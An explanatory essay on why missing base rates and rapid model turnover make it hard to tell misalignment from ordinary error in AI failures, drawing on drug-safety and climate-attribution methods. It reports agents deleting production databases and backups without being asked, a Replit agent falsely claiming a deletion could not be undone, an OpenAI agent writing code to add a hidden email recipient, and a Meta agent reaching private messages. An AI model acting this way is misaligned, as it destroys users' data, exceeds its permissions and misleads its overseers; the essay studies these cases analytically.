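# Rapid model turnover and missing base rates in attributing AI failures

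## What does it take to infer a cause from how often something happens?

Attributing an AI failure means working out why an AI system did something harmful. One possible cause is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. More ordinary causes include a misread instruction, a software fault and misuse by a person. Researchers in medicine and climate science often answer comparable questions by comparing how often an event happens with how often it would have happened without the suspected cause. Researchers often can't make that comparison for AI systems. Developers replace frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, within months, and customers run each model with different tools, instructions and permissions. As a result, few failures occur under the same conditions. Outsiders also rarely know how many runs went without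 incident for each one that failed.

The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a typical case. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent (a language model that can run commands as well as write text) called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the production database, the live one on which customers depend, and the backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, on 24 April. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting what it took to be a test volume. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent's reply listed the rules it had broken: it had guessed instead of checking, and it had run a destructive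 command that nobody requested.

Observers interpreted this differently. *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports, includes a Tom's Hardware headline in which the tool "goes rogue", while the archive's automatic classifier classified the event under lack of capability or robustness and marked it unintentional. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the agent as acting "mistakenly" after misinterpreting a routine task. Crane put more weight on the systems around the model, since Railway's interface let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which covers other incidents later that year, rejected the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

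None of these readings is based on a count. Explaining what a count could add requires four terms. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for a failure to occur, measured in units such as conversations, agent runs or miles driven. A *failure rate* is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by exposure in a stated unit, so 3 deletions in 60,000 agent runs is a rate of 1 per 20,000 runs. A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in a defined population of cases, before considering anything particular to the case at hand. That population is the *reference class*, and its cases should be similar enough to the present one for the event's frequency among them to be informative about it.

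The *background rate* is how often the event would occur without the suspected cause. It is easy to confuse with the base rate. If 1 in 20,000 runs ends in a deletion, that is a base rate for runs. If the suspected cause is misalignment, the background rate is how often runs would end in a deletion if the agent's aims were exactly what its users intended, and nobody can calculate that from the same count.

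Causal claims also differ in whether they are about a population or a single event. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is about a population and can be true even though many smokers never get the disease, while "Smoking caused this man's cancer" is about one event. *Frequency-based attribution* infers a cause in a population by comparing the observed rate of an event with the rate expected without that cause. *Case-level attribution* infers the cause of a single event, such as the one in the PocketOS dispute, from the evidence about that event.

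### The excess fraction

Suppose that patients on a new drug have 30 heart attacks in a year, and that the background rate for people like them predicts 10. Then

rate ratio = observed / expected = 30 / 10 = 3

excess fraction = (observed − expected) / observed = 20 / 30 ≈ 0.67

The excess fraction also equals 1 − 1/(rate ratio). About two thirds of the heart attacks are in excess of the background rate, and if the comparison is sound, the drug is a reasonable explanation for them.

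The calculation doesn't identify which 20 patients had heart attacks because of the drug. If nothing else is known about one of the 30 patients, two thirds is a natural estimate of the probability that the drug was responsible, but this assumes that the drug doesn't also prevent some heart attacks. The subtraction gives only the net effect. If the drug prevents 5 of the expected 10 heart attacks and causes 25 new ones, the total is still 30 and the excess is still 20, but the drug caused 25 of the 30.

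The excess fraction cannot be calculated without the expected number of events. If 30 events are observed, the excess is about 3% when 29 were expected, 90% when 3 were expected, and zero when 30 were expected. A collection of AI incidents, however large, therefore cannot yield an excess fraction by itself. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered 698 incidents from transcripts that people had posted online for *Scheming in the wild*, and they say that an estimate of how prone models are to such behaviour would need the number of interactions in which it did not occur.

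For the calculation to support a causal conclusion, three things have to hold.

Inferring a cause from frequency requires enough exposure. Three events where the background rate predicts one give a rate ratio of 3, as do 30 events where it predicts 10. If events occur independently, chance alone produces three or more in the first case about 8% of the time, but produces 30 or more in the second only about once in four million times. The second case is therefore much stronger evidence that the true rate is above background.

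The failure rate also has to be stable, or change in a known way, because the expected number of failures nearly always comes from elsewhere, such as last year's records or another group of users. If the background rate tripled in the meantime for an unrelated reason, the correct expected number is 30 and the excess disappears. For AI systems, the threat to stability is turnover, the replacement of one model version (a fixed set of trained weights, released under one name) by another in actual use. Changes in the deployment configuration can also make the rate unstable. The configuration is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in use: instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and task. An agent that gains permission to delete volumes on Tuesday has a different failure rate from then on, even though its weights are the same.

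Finally, inferring a cause requires a comparison with cases where the suspected cause is absent. Drug researchers can look at patients who did not take the drug, and climate scientists can simulate a world without human greenhouse gas emissions. The comparison cases should be similar in everything else that affects the outcome. Companies that give an agent access to their live systems may also keep poor backups. If they do, simply comparing them with more cautious companies would also blame the agent for the effects of the poor backups.

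### Two missing baselines

Drug safety investigators try to establish whether a drug caused a harm. A heart attack in someone who takes the drug usually looks like any other heart attack, so examining the patient reveals little and investigators have to rely mostly on comparing rates. With AI agents, investigators often know whether the product caused the harm without comparing rates. The Cursor agent, for example, deleted PocketOS's data through one identifiable call to Railway, but why it did so is still disputed.

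Even detailed records of a failure can leave its cause uncertain. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a report on one of its own agents, an internal research model in a training run. Cornelißen (2026) describes the episode in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the software compressed the agent's context by replacing the session history with a summary. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It took the script's absence as a sign that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and wrote code that would add a hidden recipient to outgoing email. The code never ran. OpenAI therefore knew the system, the date, the task and the approximate step at which the behaviour changed.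 Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company believed the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections" (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The company added that it was uncertain.

A failure may begin outside the model even when it is clear which system acted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned memory shared between agents looked like model misalignment. The user sees only the final action, which depends on the agent's training, retrieved memories, tool outputs and task. The agent may explain the action fluently and still not mention the component that caused the failure.

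Because there are two questions, two background rates may be missing. One is how often the same harm happens without AI, which here means how often engineers and ordinary scripts wipe production databases while doing the same amount of the same work. The other is how often ordinary causes, such as misread instructions or missing information, produce similar AI failures.

The rate at which humans cause a failure can't substitute for the rate at which ordinary faults in agents cause it. Suppose coding agents cause 30 deletions over a large number of runs, and human engineers would have caused 10 in the same work. Two thirds of the deletions are then excess, which is useful to a company deciding whether to use agents. But the company has learnt nothing about misalignment, because a merely clumsy agent would produce the same excess. To learn about misalignment, it would need to know how many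 deletions ordinary faults produce in agents of this kind. If ordinary faults account for 28, only 2 are left for misalignment or any other cause that the estimate omitted. If they account for 5, there are 25 left to explain.

Researchers could in principle measure the rate without AI if firms cooperated. The rate of ordinary AI failures is harder to measure, and not only because of secrecy or the effort involved. A drug study can easily find people who have not taken the drug, but finding an otherwise identical agent known to have no misaligned aims would already require a reliable test for misalignment.

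One could instead sort known failures by cause and count how many fall under each, but this requires first deciding what caused each failure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the line between being "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" inherently blurred, and they concede that capability limits may explain the database deletions in their collection better than any covert aim does. They also instructed their automatic classifier to label unclear cases as mundane errors. This is a sensible precaution against alarmism, but the proportion of ordinary failures calculated from such labels would partly reflect that instruction.

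*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) avoids the problem by defining what it calls cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, such as overlooking an important input, without implying a human-like mental state. Analysts can count these errors with some consistency, but the counts don't help answer the question about aims.

Public statements about AI failures often assume both kinds of number without giving either. When Meta's agent Muse gained access to employees' private Signal messages, a company spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated incidents" and blamed several other worrying actions on hallucination, a model's production of baseless output. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article that relays the exchange, mentions more than 24 internal posts about the agent's unprompted actions. Calling the incidents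 "isolated" is a claim about the failure rate, and the number of posts is little help in checking it without a measure of how much the agent was used. The hallucination explanation appeals to an ordinary cause and may well be right, but it would need support from the particular cases because it came with no figure for how often hallucination leads an agent into someone's messages.

### Which cases count as similar?

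Even if someone published reliable failure rates, broken down in every useful way, it would still be unclear which of them applied to PocketOS. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever a single event fits several descriptions and its probability changes with the description. Critics had long raised it against frequentism, the view that probabilities are relative frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival views face it as well. Those who take probability to be a physical tendency, a logical relation or a rational degree of belief must also say what it is relative to, or their theories give no guidance about which probabilities to adopt. Hájek responds by treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. This clarifies the concept, but an investigator still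 needs some other way to decide which condition to use.

The PocketOS deletion has plenty of neighbours, and they resemble it in different respects.

- In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, as Fortune (2025) reported. The user, Jason Lemkin, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. By the account of his own firm, SaaStr, the development and production databases also turned out to be one and the same. TechTarget quotes Lemkin calling the agent deceptive, and notes that it falsely claimed the deletion was impossible to reverse.
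- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same developer as the one at PocketOS, confused a production database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that took an instruction to "clear the cache" and erased a user's entire drive.

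If we group PocketOS with agents that broke explicit rules, the group will include the Replit case, with its false claim, and misalignment will look like a real possibility. We could instead group it with agents that had sweeping permissions in poorly separated environments. Replit also belongs in that group because of its shared database, but there a mistake will seem more likely. Both groupings are defensible, so a conclusion that was supposed to rest on frequencies depends a good deal on which grouping we choose.

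The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But a class as narrow as Claude Opus 4.6 working inside Cursor, with a broad Railway token and a credential mismatch, may have only one member. Broader classes can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that misaligned aims cause 1% of all destructive actions by Opus 4.6 and 20% of destructive actions, by any model, that break an explicit rule. The PocketOS deletion belongs to both classes, and a preference for the narrower class can't decide between 1% and 20% because neither class is contained in the other. A short-lived model is also unlikely to produce enough cases for reliable statistics on the overlap.

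Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not help much either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs, which is where the reference class problem arises. More data helps only to a limited extent. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* defends statistical methods that reduce the problem when making many predictions at once, but grants that they cannot solve it for an individual case. A developer with logs of millions of runs might therefore forecast next month's deletions fairly well but still have no settled probability that misaligned aims caused the deletion at PocketOS.

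## How does drug safety find a cause in reports of harm?

Drug regulators rarely have records as complete as a developer's log of runs. Much of what they learn about a medicine after approving it comes from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect the medicine has harmed someone. Collecting and assessing these reports is a large part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use.

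*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), charts the growth of two databases, the World Health Organization's global VigiBase and the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Both now receive millions of reports a year. CIOMS attributes the growth to new products and more patients taking them, and the Covid-19 pandemic added a surge. More reports therefore don't necessarily mean that medicines have become more dangerous. The FAERS totals may also count one case several times, because follow-up reports can appear as separate entries.

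Even millions of reports don't yield a failure rate for a drug. *Trust but Verify*, an article by Ball, Talal and colleagues, some of them FDA staff, gives three reasons: many harms go unreported, nobody has accurate figures for how many people took the drug, and the database contains no untreated patients for comparison.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators partly get round the missing denominator with disproportionality analysis. It compares the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event with the share among reports for other drugs. Suppose a database holds 80,000 reports:

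| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 400 | 79,400 | 79,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (20 / 200) / (400 / 79,800) = 10% / 0.5% ≈ 20

If drug X's reports resembled everyone else's, about one of the 200 would name the event.

A common screening rule flags a drug and an event for attention when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, in which case it would exceed 4 by chance a little less than 5% of the time. In this example it is about 345. These cut-offs are conventions. Regulators also use Bayesian methods that pull a ratio towards 1 when it depends on very few reports. Without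 this adjustment, a single report of a very rare event could rank at the top of the list. According to CIOMS, researchers conceived of disproportionality analysis in the 1970s, and safety organisations began using it in the late 1990s to direct specialists' attention.

A pair that passes the screen is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't establish a cause, because the PRR's denominator is a number of reports rather than patients. The table above would be the same whether ten thousand or ten million people took drug X. The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If drug X caused fewer headaches and its 180 other reports fell to 60, the event's share would rise from 10% to 25% and the PRR from about 20 to about 50, even though the event was no more common.

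The PRR also depends on who takes the drug. If drug X treats heart disease and the event is a heart attack, a high PRR is likely even if the drug is harmless. Publicity can also raise the PRR, since a doctor who has just read about a suspected reaction is more likely to report the next one.

After detecting a signal, investigators therefore check that it is credible and then test it against independent data, such as medical records that include people who didn't take the drug. They also read the individual reports, but experts often disagree about whether the drug caused the event. Ball and colleagues describe an FDA study in which three experts judged this for each report. When the researchers grouped the answers into "possible" or better and "unlikely" or "unassessable", all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

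### Fifteen infants and a rotavirus vaccine

Vaccine investigators often have an advantage because manufacturers know roughly how many doses they have distributed. Investigators can multiply exposure by a background rate to get the expected number of cases, then compare it with the observed number. This is called observed-against-expected analysis.

The best-known example began in August 1998, when the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By 7 July 1999 the national Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into another, among vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published that month, took its background rate from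 New York hospital records for 1991–1997. Before the vaccine existed, there were 51 hospitalisations for intussusception per 100,000 infant-years, where one infant-year is one infant observed for a year. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June. For the week after each dose, this gives

1,500,000 doses × 1/52 year ≈ 28,800 infant-years

28,800 × 51 / 100,000 ≈ 15 expected cases

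VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before 1 June. This was slightly fewer than expected, so a strict comparison with the background rate gave no signal.

CDC was still worried, partly because doctors report only some of the cases they see. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 account of the episode, puts under-reporting at about 50%. Doubling the 11 reported cases gives about 22, more than the 15 expected. VAERS had also received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years.

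The timing was more striking. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill within a week of a dose and only one in the week after that. If the vaccine made no difference, the two weeks should have had similar numbers of cases. This comparison can be made without knowing the number of doses, and under-reporting affects it only if doctors report early cases more readily than later ones. They may well do so, because an illness three days after an injection looks more suspicious than one twelve days after, so the clustering was good evidence that the vaccine caused the illness but didn't prove it.

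Two small studies also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. In a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. The higher figure came from a single infant, and the 95% confidence interval for the age-adjusted ratio ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's rate of 292 came from three infants. On 16 July 1999 CDC recommended postponing vaccination, though it said the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. Waiting also carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

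Larger studies then confirmed the link. CDC reports that a comparison of 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not found a 37-fold increase in risk three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children in managed care found a 30-fold increase over the same period. Because intussusception is rare, these increases meant only one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

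The number of reports was a poor guide throughout. By the end of 1999, VAERS held 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August. Doctors presumably connected many of the additional cases with the vaccine only after the July announcement. When a different rotavirus vaccine came into use in 2006, VAERS received 160 reports of intussusception in the first 20 months, more than ten times the number that had halted RotaShield. Yet the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that this was no more than the background rate predicted for the three weeks after vaccination. The cases again clustered in the first week, so investigators kept monitoring them, but early studies of medical records found no increase in risk.

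### Dividing the same reports among versions

All the RotaShield reports concerned one product. Suppose a product has 60 reports of some event where the background rate predicts 30. The ratio is 2, and a harmless product would get 60 or more reports by chance only about once in a million times. Now suppose the manufacturer had replaced the product every month, so the same 60 reports covered 12 equally used versions. Each version has five reports where the background rate predicts 2.5. The ratio is still 2, but a harmless version would get five or more reports by chance about 11% of the time.

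| | Reports | Expected | Ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 60 | 30 | 2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| Each of 12 versions | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.6 to 4.7 |

Screening each version separately would also miss the problem. Each version meets the PRR thresholds for number of reports and ratio, but its chi-squared value is only about 2.5, which is too low to flag it. For all 60 reports together, the value is about 30.

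The reports can be added together again if there is some reason, apart from the total itself, to think that the versions share a cause. Otherwise, the total may misrepresent the individual versions. If 11 versions were harmless and one caused all the excess, the product as a whole would still have 60 reports and a ratio of 2. But the harmless versions would have about 2.5 reports each and the dangerous one about 32, which is 13 times its expected number, so the pooled ratio would be wrong for every version.

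### Influenza vaccines change too

Medicine can use frequencies even when its products change, so change alone doesn't explain why AI can't. Manufacturers change the virus strains in influenza vaccines most years to keep up with the viruses in circulation. *The safety of seasonal influenza vaccines in Australian children in 2013* lists the three strains in that year's vaccines, two of which differ from those in the 2010 vaccine. Investigators still compare one season with another, and in 2010 they found a serious problem this way within weeks.

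Western Australia had offered free influenza vaccination to children under five since 2008. In 2010 the programme began on 8 March, and the state suspended it on 22 April because of fevers and febrile convulsions (seizures triggered by fever in young children). Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed the evidence in a status report that July. At the time of the suspension, the TGA had received 25 reports of convulsions after influenza vaccination in children under ten, compared with five in the first half of 2008 and one in the first half of 2009. Uptake in Western Australia was similar in 2009 and 2010, so extra vaccinations couldn't explain the increase there.

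The comparison between seasons worked because the outcome had stayed the same and its background rate was known. Doctors could easily recognise a febrile convulsion, and the convulsions after vaccination looked like any others. Western Australian emergency departments had records for the same months of 2008 and 2009, and neither year showed anything like the 2010 pattern. In 2010, cases rose as soon as vaccination began, disappeared on Sundays and over Easter, when few children would have had injections, and returned to their earlier level once the programme stopped.

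The manufacturing process for the suspected vaccine, Fluvax, had also stayed mostly the same. According to the TGA, its Australian manufacturer, CSL, had made three changes since the 2009 season to increase virus yield, but inspectors who reviewed the validation data found no sign that these had affected quality.

*The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions* (Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy, 2015) cites a Western Australian study that found 62 febrile seizures after 14,096 doses of CSL's vaccines, or 4.4 per 1,000, and none after 4,720 doses of a competitor, Influvac. At CSL's rate, those 4,720 doses would have produced about 21 seizures. In US medical records for children under three, the rate in the week after influenza vaccination was 0.16 per 1,000.

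These figures leave little doubt that CSL's 2010 vaccine caused the seizures. It took longer to work out why, and different comparisons suggested different causes. Between 2009 and 2010, CSL used mostly the same process but the strains changed, so comparing the two years suggests the strains were responsible. Other brands in 2010 contained the same strains but were made differently, so comparing CSL's vaccine with them suggests its manufacturing process was the cause.

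CSL's own researchers emphasised the new strains. According to the TGA's summary of their findings, these strains provoked a stronger immune response, and the company's standard production method left behind viral components from them that stimulated the immune system further. Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy emphasise the production process, because fevers were also common in two trials of earlier CSL vaccines that contained neither of the strains CSL blamed. Up to 39.5% and 28.6% of the youngest children in those trials developed fevers, while 6–8% was typical for other manufacturers' vaccines. They also point out that CSL's main laboratory results came from the blood of only ten children under five.

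Both explanations can be right if the seizures required the combination. The excess fraction would then be close to 100% in each comparison, and the two fractions would add up to nearly 200% of the seizures. An AI failure can also require a combination of causes. The PocketOS deletion required both an agent that guessed and a cloud interface that let one call erase everything. Investigators would attribute the deletion to the agent if they compared that agent with more careful ones, or to the interface if they compared that interface with safer ones.

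The earlier seasons supplied an expected number of seizures, but they didn't predict that the 2010 vaccine would be unsafe. CSL's two earlier trials had recorded one febrile seizure each, among 197 and 710 children, and there was no cluster in Western Australia in 2009, when Fluvax accounted for at least half of the doses given to children there. Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy think the high fever rates should have been a warning, because fever precedes a febrile seizure and is far more common. If they are right, monitoring a frequent, milder event such as fever can reveal more about the next version than counting rare, serious ones.

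The other treatments a patient receives can also change between seasons. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a review, describes a US signal for febrile seizures in the 2010–11 season that didn't recur in later ones. The risk was higher when children received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same time, so a change in vaccination schedules could make two seasons differ even if the influenza vaccine had the same effect in both. Similarly, adding a tool or permission to an AI agent's deployment configuration could change how often it fails even if the model stayed the same.

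Frequent replacement alone therefore doesn't prevent investigators from using frequencies to find a cause. When an influenza vaccine changes, the changed component is known, and doctors count the same outcome before and after. But a new model version may differ from the last in its training data, training methods and surrounding software all at once, and misaligned action has no definition as settled as that of a febrile convulsion.

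### Algorithmovigilance

Monitoring algorithms as regulators monitor drugs is called "algorithmovigilance", a term Embi proposed in 2021 for work on the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) develop the proposal in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* and suggest that it also applies outside medicine.

They would let anyone who deals with a medical AI system, including patients, report a suspected harm. The report would describe the error, the system, the other software involved and the clinical setting, and hospitals would use common terms so that investigators could combine their reports. Investigators would then try to reproduce the error and examine what each component contributed, much as doctors sometimes stop and restart a drug. Each system would also come with a list of its known adverse events by frequency. European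 drug labels already do this, on a scale from "very common" (at least 1 in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000).

A hospital could probably calculate such frequencies for a system that reads eye scans, since it can count the scans and have specialists check a sample. One use of a general-purpose agent is harder to define. Even with an agreed definition, calling a failure "very rare" would require data on tens of thousands of uses, all of the same version if the label is to describe that version.

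Balendran and colleagues recognise that AI systems change more easily than drugs. Developers can update them at varying intervals and with varying guarantees of performance, and how well a system works depends on the clinical workflow and other software around it. They therefore doubt that existing schemes such as MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, will be enough. They suggest, among other things, using software platforms to track changes between versions and checking that an updated model hasn't become worse on existing data. These steps would help an investigator establish what changed, but not decide when reports about an old version still count as evidence about a new one.

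For medical AI, regulation makes this less urgent. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" systems, which don't change after approval, although the FDA has been considering rules for adaptive ones. Investigators can add up the reports about a locked system because they all concern the same product. The coding agent at PocketOS needed no such approval, and its developer could replace the model at any time.

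Disproportionality analysis needs no exposure data, so it may be easier to apply to AI. Balendran and colleagues cite an OECD count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. In a collection of that size, an analyst could compare the share of one agent's reports that describe deleted data with the share for all other agents. Press coverage would distort the result, because journalists are more likely to write about a deleted company database than a wrong answer, and about a famous product than an obscure one. A high ratio could still give a developer reason to inspect the agent's permissions or its handling of credentials. But it wouldn't show whether misaligned aims or clumsiness caused the deletions, and neither would finding that the agent deleted more data than human engineers would.

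## How does climate science attribute a single extreme event?

To attribute an extreme event, climate scientists have to estimate how often it would have happened in a cooler climate that nobody can observe today. Drug investigators can compare people who took a medicine with people who didn't, but climate scientists have no unexposed group because the whole Earth has been exposed to the same emissions. Resilience's *The Scientific Challenge of Extreme Weather Attributions* (2016) traces the method to a 2003 paper by Myles Allen of Oxford University, who proposed using climate models to work out how much of the risk of an event came from human activity. The first study of this kind examined the European heatwave of 2003, according to *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*.

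Researchers in this field usually avoid asking whether climate change "caused" a heatwave, because unusual weather always contributes too. They ask instead how much climate change altered the probability of an event at least as severe. If p1 is that probability in today's climate and p0 is the probability without human emissions, then

probability ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

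Suppose a heatwave now has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring each year and would once have had a 1 in 100 chance. The probability ratio is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.9. The earlier probability, p0, is a background rate. The fraction of attributable risk is the same as the excess fraction, so it can't be used to identify which heatwaves were the extra ones.

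### Estimating the two probabilities

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes how World Weather Attribution, a group that often publishes within weeks of a disaster, makes these estimates. The group first chooses which events to study, preferably by how much damage they did rather than by the likely result. Some bias remains because events that climate change has made rarer seldom happen, so researchers have few chances to study them.

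The analysts then reduce the event to one number and a threshold, such as the highest three-day average rainfall of the year along a stretch of the US Gulf Coast. This explicit choice sets the reference class and affects the answer. For example, averaging temperatures over a large area removes local noise, which tends to raise the probability ratio. Philip and colleagues therefore want analysts to write down the definition and their reasons for it.

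The next step is to examine the historical record, which ideally covers 150 years of consistent measurements but hardly ever does. Weather stations move and instruments change, and one Dutch station's record contains a false jump of 2°C around 1950. If fewer readings go missing over time, the data will also show more extremes even when the weather hasn't changed. An archive of AI incidents would show a similar false trend if journalists became more attentive.

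Simply counting past events rarely works, because the event is often rarer than the record is long. Analysts instead fit a curve to the highest value of each year, and this lets moderately hot years provide information about extremely hot ones. The usual curve is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. It gives the probability that a year's maximum stays at or below x as

P(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

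The location μ is roughly a typical year's maximum, the scale σ measures how much the maximum varies, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability of more extreme values falls. When ξ is negative, as it usually is for heat, the distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ, and higher values have zero probability.

So far this assumes a stable climate. To allow for warming, the analysts let the location depend on a covariate, which is a measured variable that helps to predict the outcome. They use the global mean temperature T, smoothed over four years to remove most of the effect of El Niño:

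μ = μ0 + αT

The analysts estimate α, the number of degrees local extremes warm per degree of global warming, from the record. For temperature, they assume that σ and ξ stay the same, so the curve shifts upwards without changing shape. They can then evaluate it at today's global temperature to get p1 and at the late nineteenth century's to get p0.

In an invented example of how the ratio behaves, σ = 1.5°C, ξ = −0.2, and warming has moved μ from 30°C to 32.4°C.

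| Threshold | Chance per year in the cooler climate | Chance per year now | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 1 in 46 | 1 in 4 | 12 |
| 36°C | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 27 | 117 |
| 38°C | none (the ceiling was 37.5°C) | 1 in 960 | infinite |

The warming is 2.4°C in every row, but the ratio ranges from 12 to infinity, so analysts also report the change in intensity, meaning how much hotter or wetter an equally rare event has become. The ratio is more stable for heavy rain, which usually has no such ceiling. Philip and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 Louisiana floods which found that warming had made such rainfall about 2.8 times as likely (a fraction of attributable risk of 0.64) and about 17% heavier.

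A trend in the record could still have a cause other than human emissions. The analysts therefore use climate models, which calculate the behaviour of the atmosphere from physics, to compare runs with and without those emissions. One such comparison found that rainfall like that of Storm Desmond, which flooded northern England and Scotland in 2015, now has about a 1 in 5 chance of occurring each year, compared with about 1 in 10 without human emissions.

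Analysts use a climate model only if it reproduces the scale and shape of the observed extremes. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and colleagues do not accept the result as a robust attribution. Analysts average the observations and the climate models when they agree, and make no attribution when their trends are incompatible. In India, for instance, many climate models showed strong warming on the hottest afternoon of the year, while the observations showed no trend. The models left out irrigation and probably underestimated the effect of air pollution, both of which cool the surface, so the researchers judged them unfit for the purpose.

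### A baseline that moves slowly

The climate also changes, but the attribution method can account for warming because it is slow, follows a variable that scientists measure, and can be simulated from known physics.

*Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* estimates that the likelihood of a heatwave like the one that struck the Pacific Northwest in 2021 is doubling every 20 years, with a range of 10 to 50 years. That is about 3.5% a year, so a record from ten years ago needs only a modest correction. By contrast, a frontier AI model may have been replaced twice in a single year.

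Climate scientists studying a heatwave also calculate a ratio for the heat alone and discuss the trend in preparedness separately. Preparedness affects how much harm the heat does, and it often changes faster than the weather. Philip and colleagues note that heat deaths in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after heat plans were introduced following the 2003 heatwave. AI incidents often become known because of the damage they did, which depends on factors such as whether the customer kept usable backups.

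For AI models, the most obvious counterpart to global temperature is a capability score, a number that summarises how well a model version does on a set of tests. If the rate of unrequested deletions followed this score closely, an analyst could fit one curve to many versions and use it to estimate the rate for a new one. But the score would first have to meet several conditions that global temperature meets.

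Climate scientists know that warming makes heatwaves hotter in most places, but a more capable AI agent could fail more or less often. It may misread fewer instructions and so delete fewer databases by mistake. It may also be better at getting around obstacles in ways nobody wanted, and customers who trust it may give it broader permissions. If ordinary errors fell while misaligned actions rose, the total number of failures could stay flat and hide both changes.

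The score would also have to account for most of the change in the failure rate. Philip and colleagues assume this about global temperature and warn that the assumption sometimes fails. For winter storms in Europe, changes in the roughness of the land surface appear to matter much more than climate change. A single AI release can change training methods, safeguards and tools together. Each version provides only one data point relating score to failure rate, however many runs its developer has logged, so a handful of versions isn't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

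Analysts also get almost the same results whether they measure global warming by carbon dioxide concentration or by smoothed global temperature, which have a correlation of 0.93. By contrast, two capability tests can rank the same AI models in different orders, and test developers replace tests when scores approach the maximum.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Climate scientists can use physics to estimate the effect of emissions without relying on the record of past heatwaves. No comparable theory can predict, from an AI model's training data or test scores, how often it will fail. A developer can re-run an existing model with altered instructions or tools, but has no version known to be free of misaligned aims to compare it with.

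### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

Even when the baseline changes slowly and is well measured, an event can be so extreme that past observations are a poor guide to how rare it is. In late June 2021 a heatwave struck the north-western United States and western Canada. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and British Columbia had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths.

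*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) studied the highest daily maximum temperature of the year, averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. In 2021 this was 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C in data from 1950 onwards.

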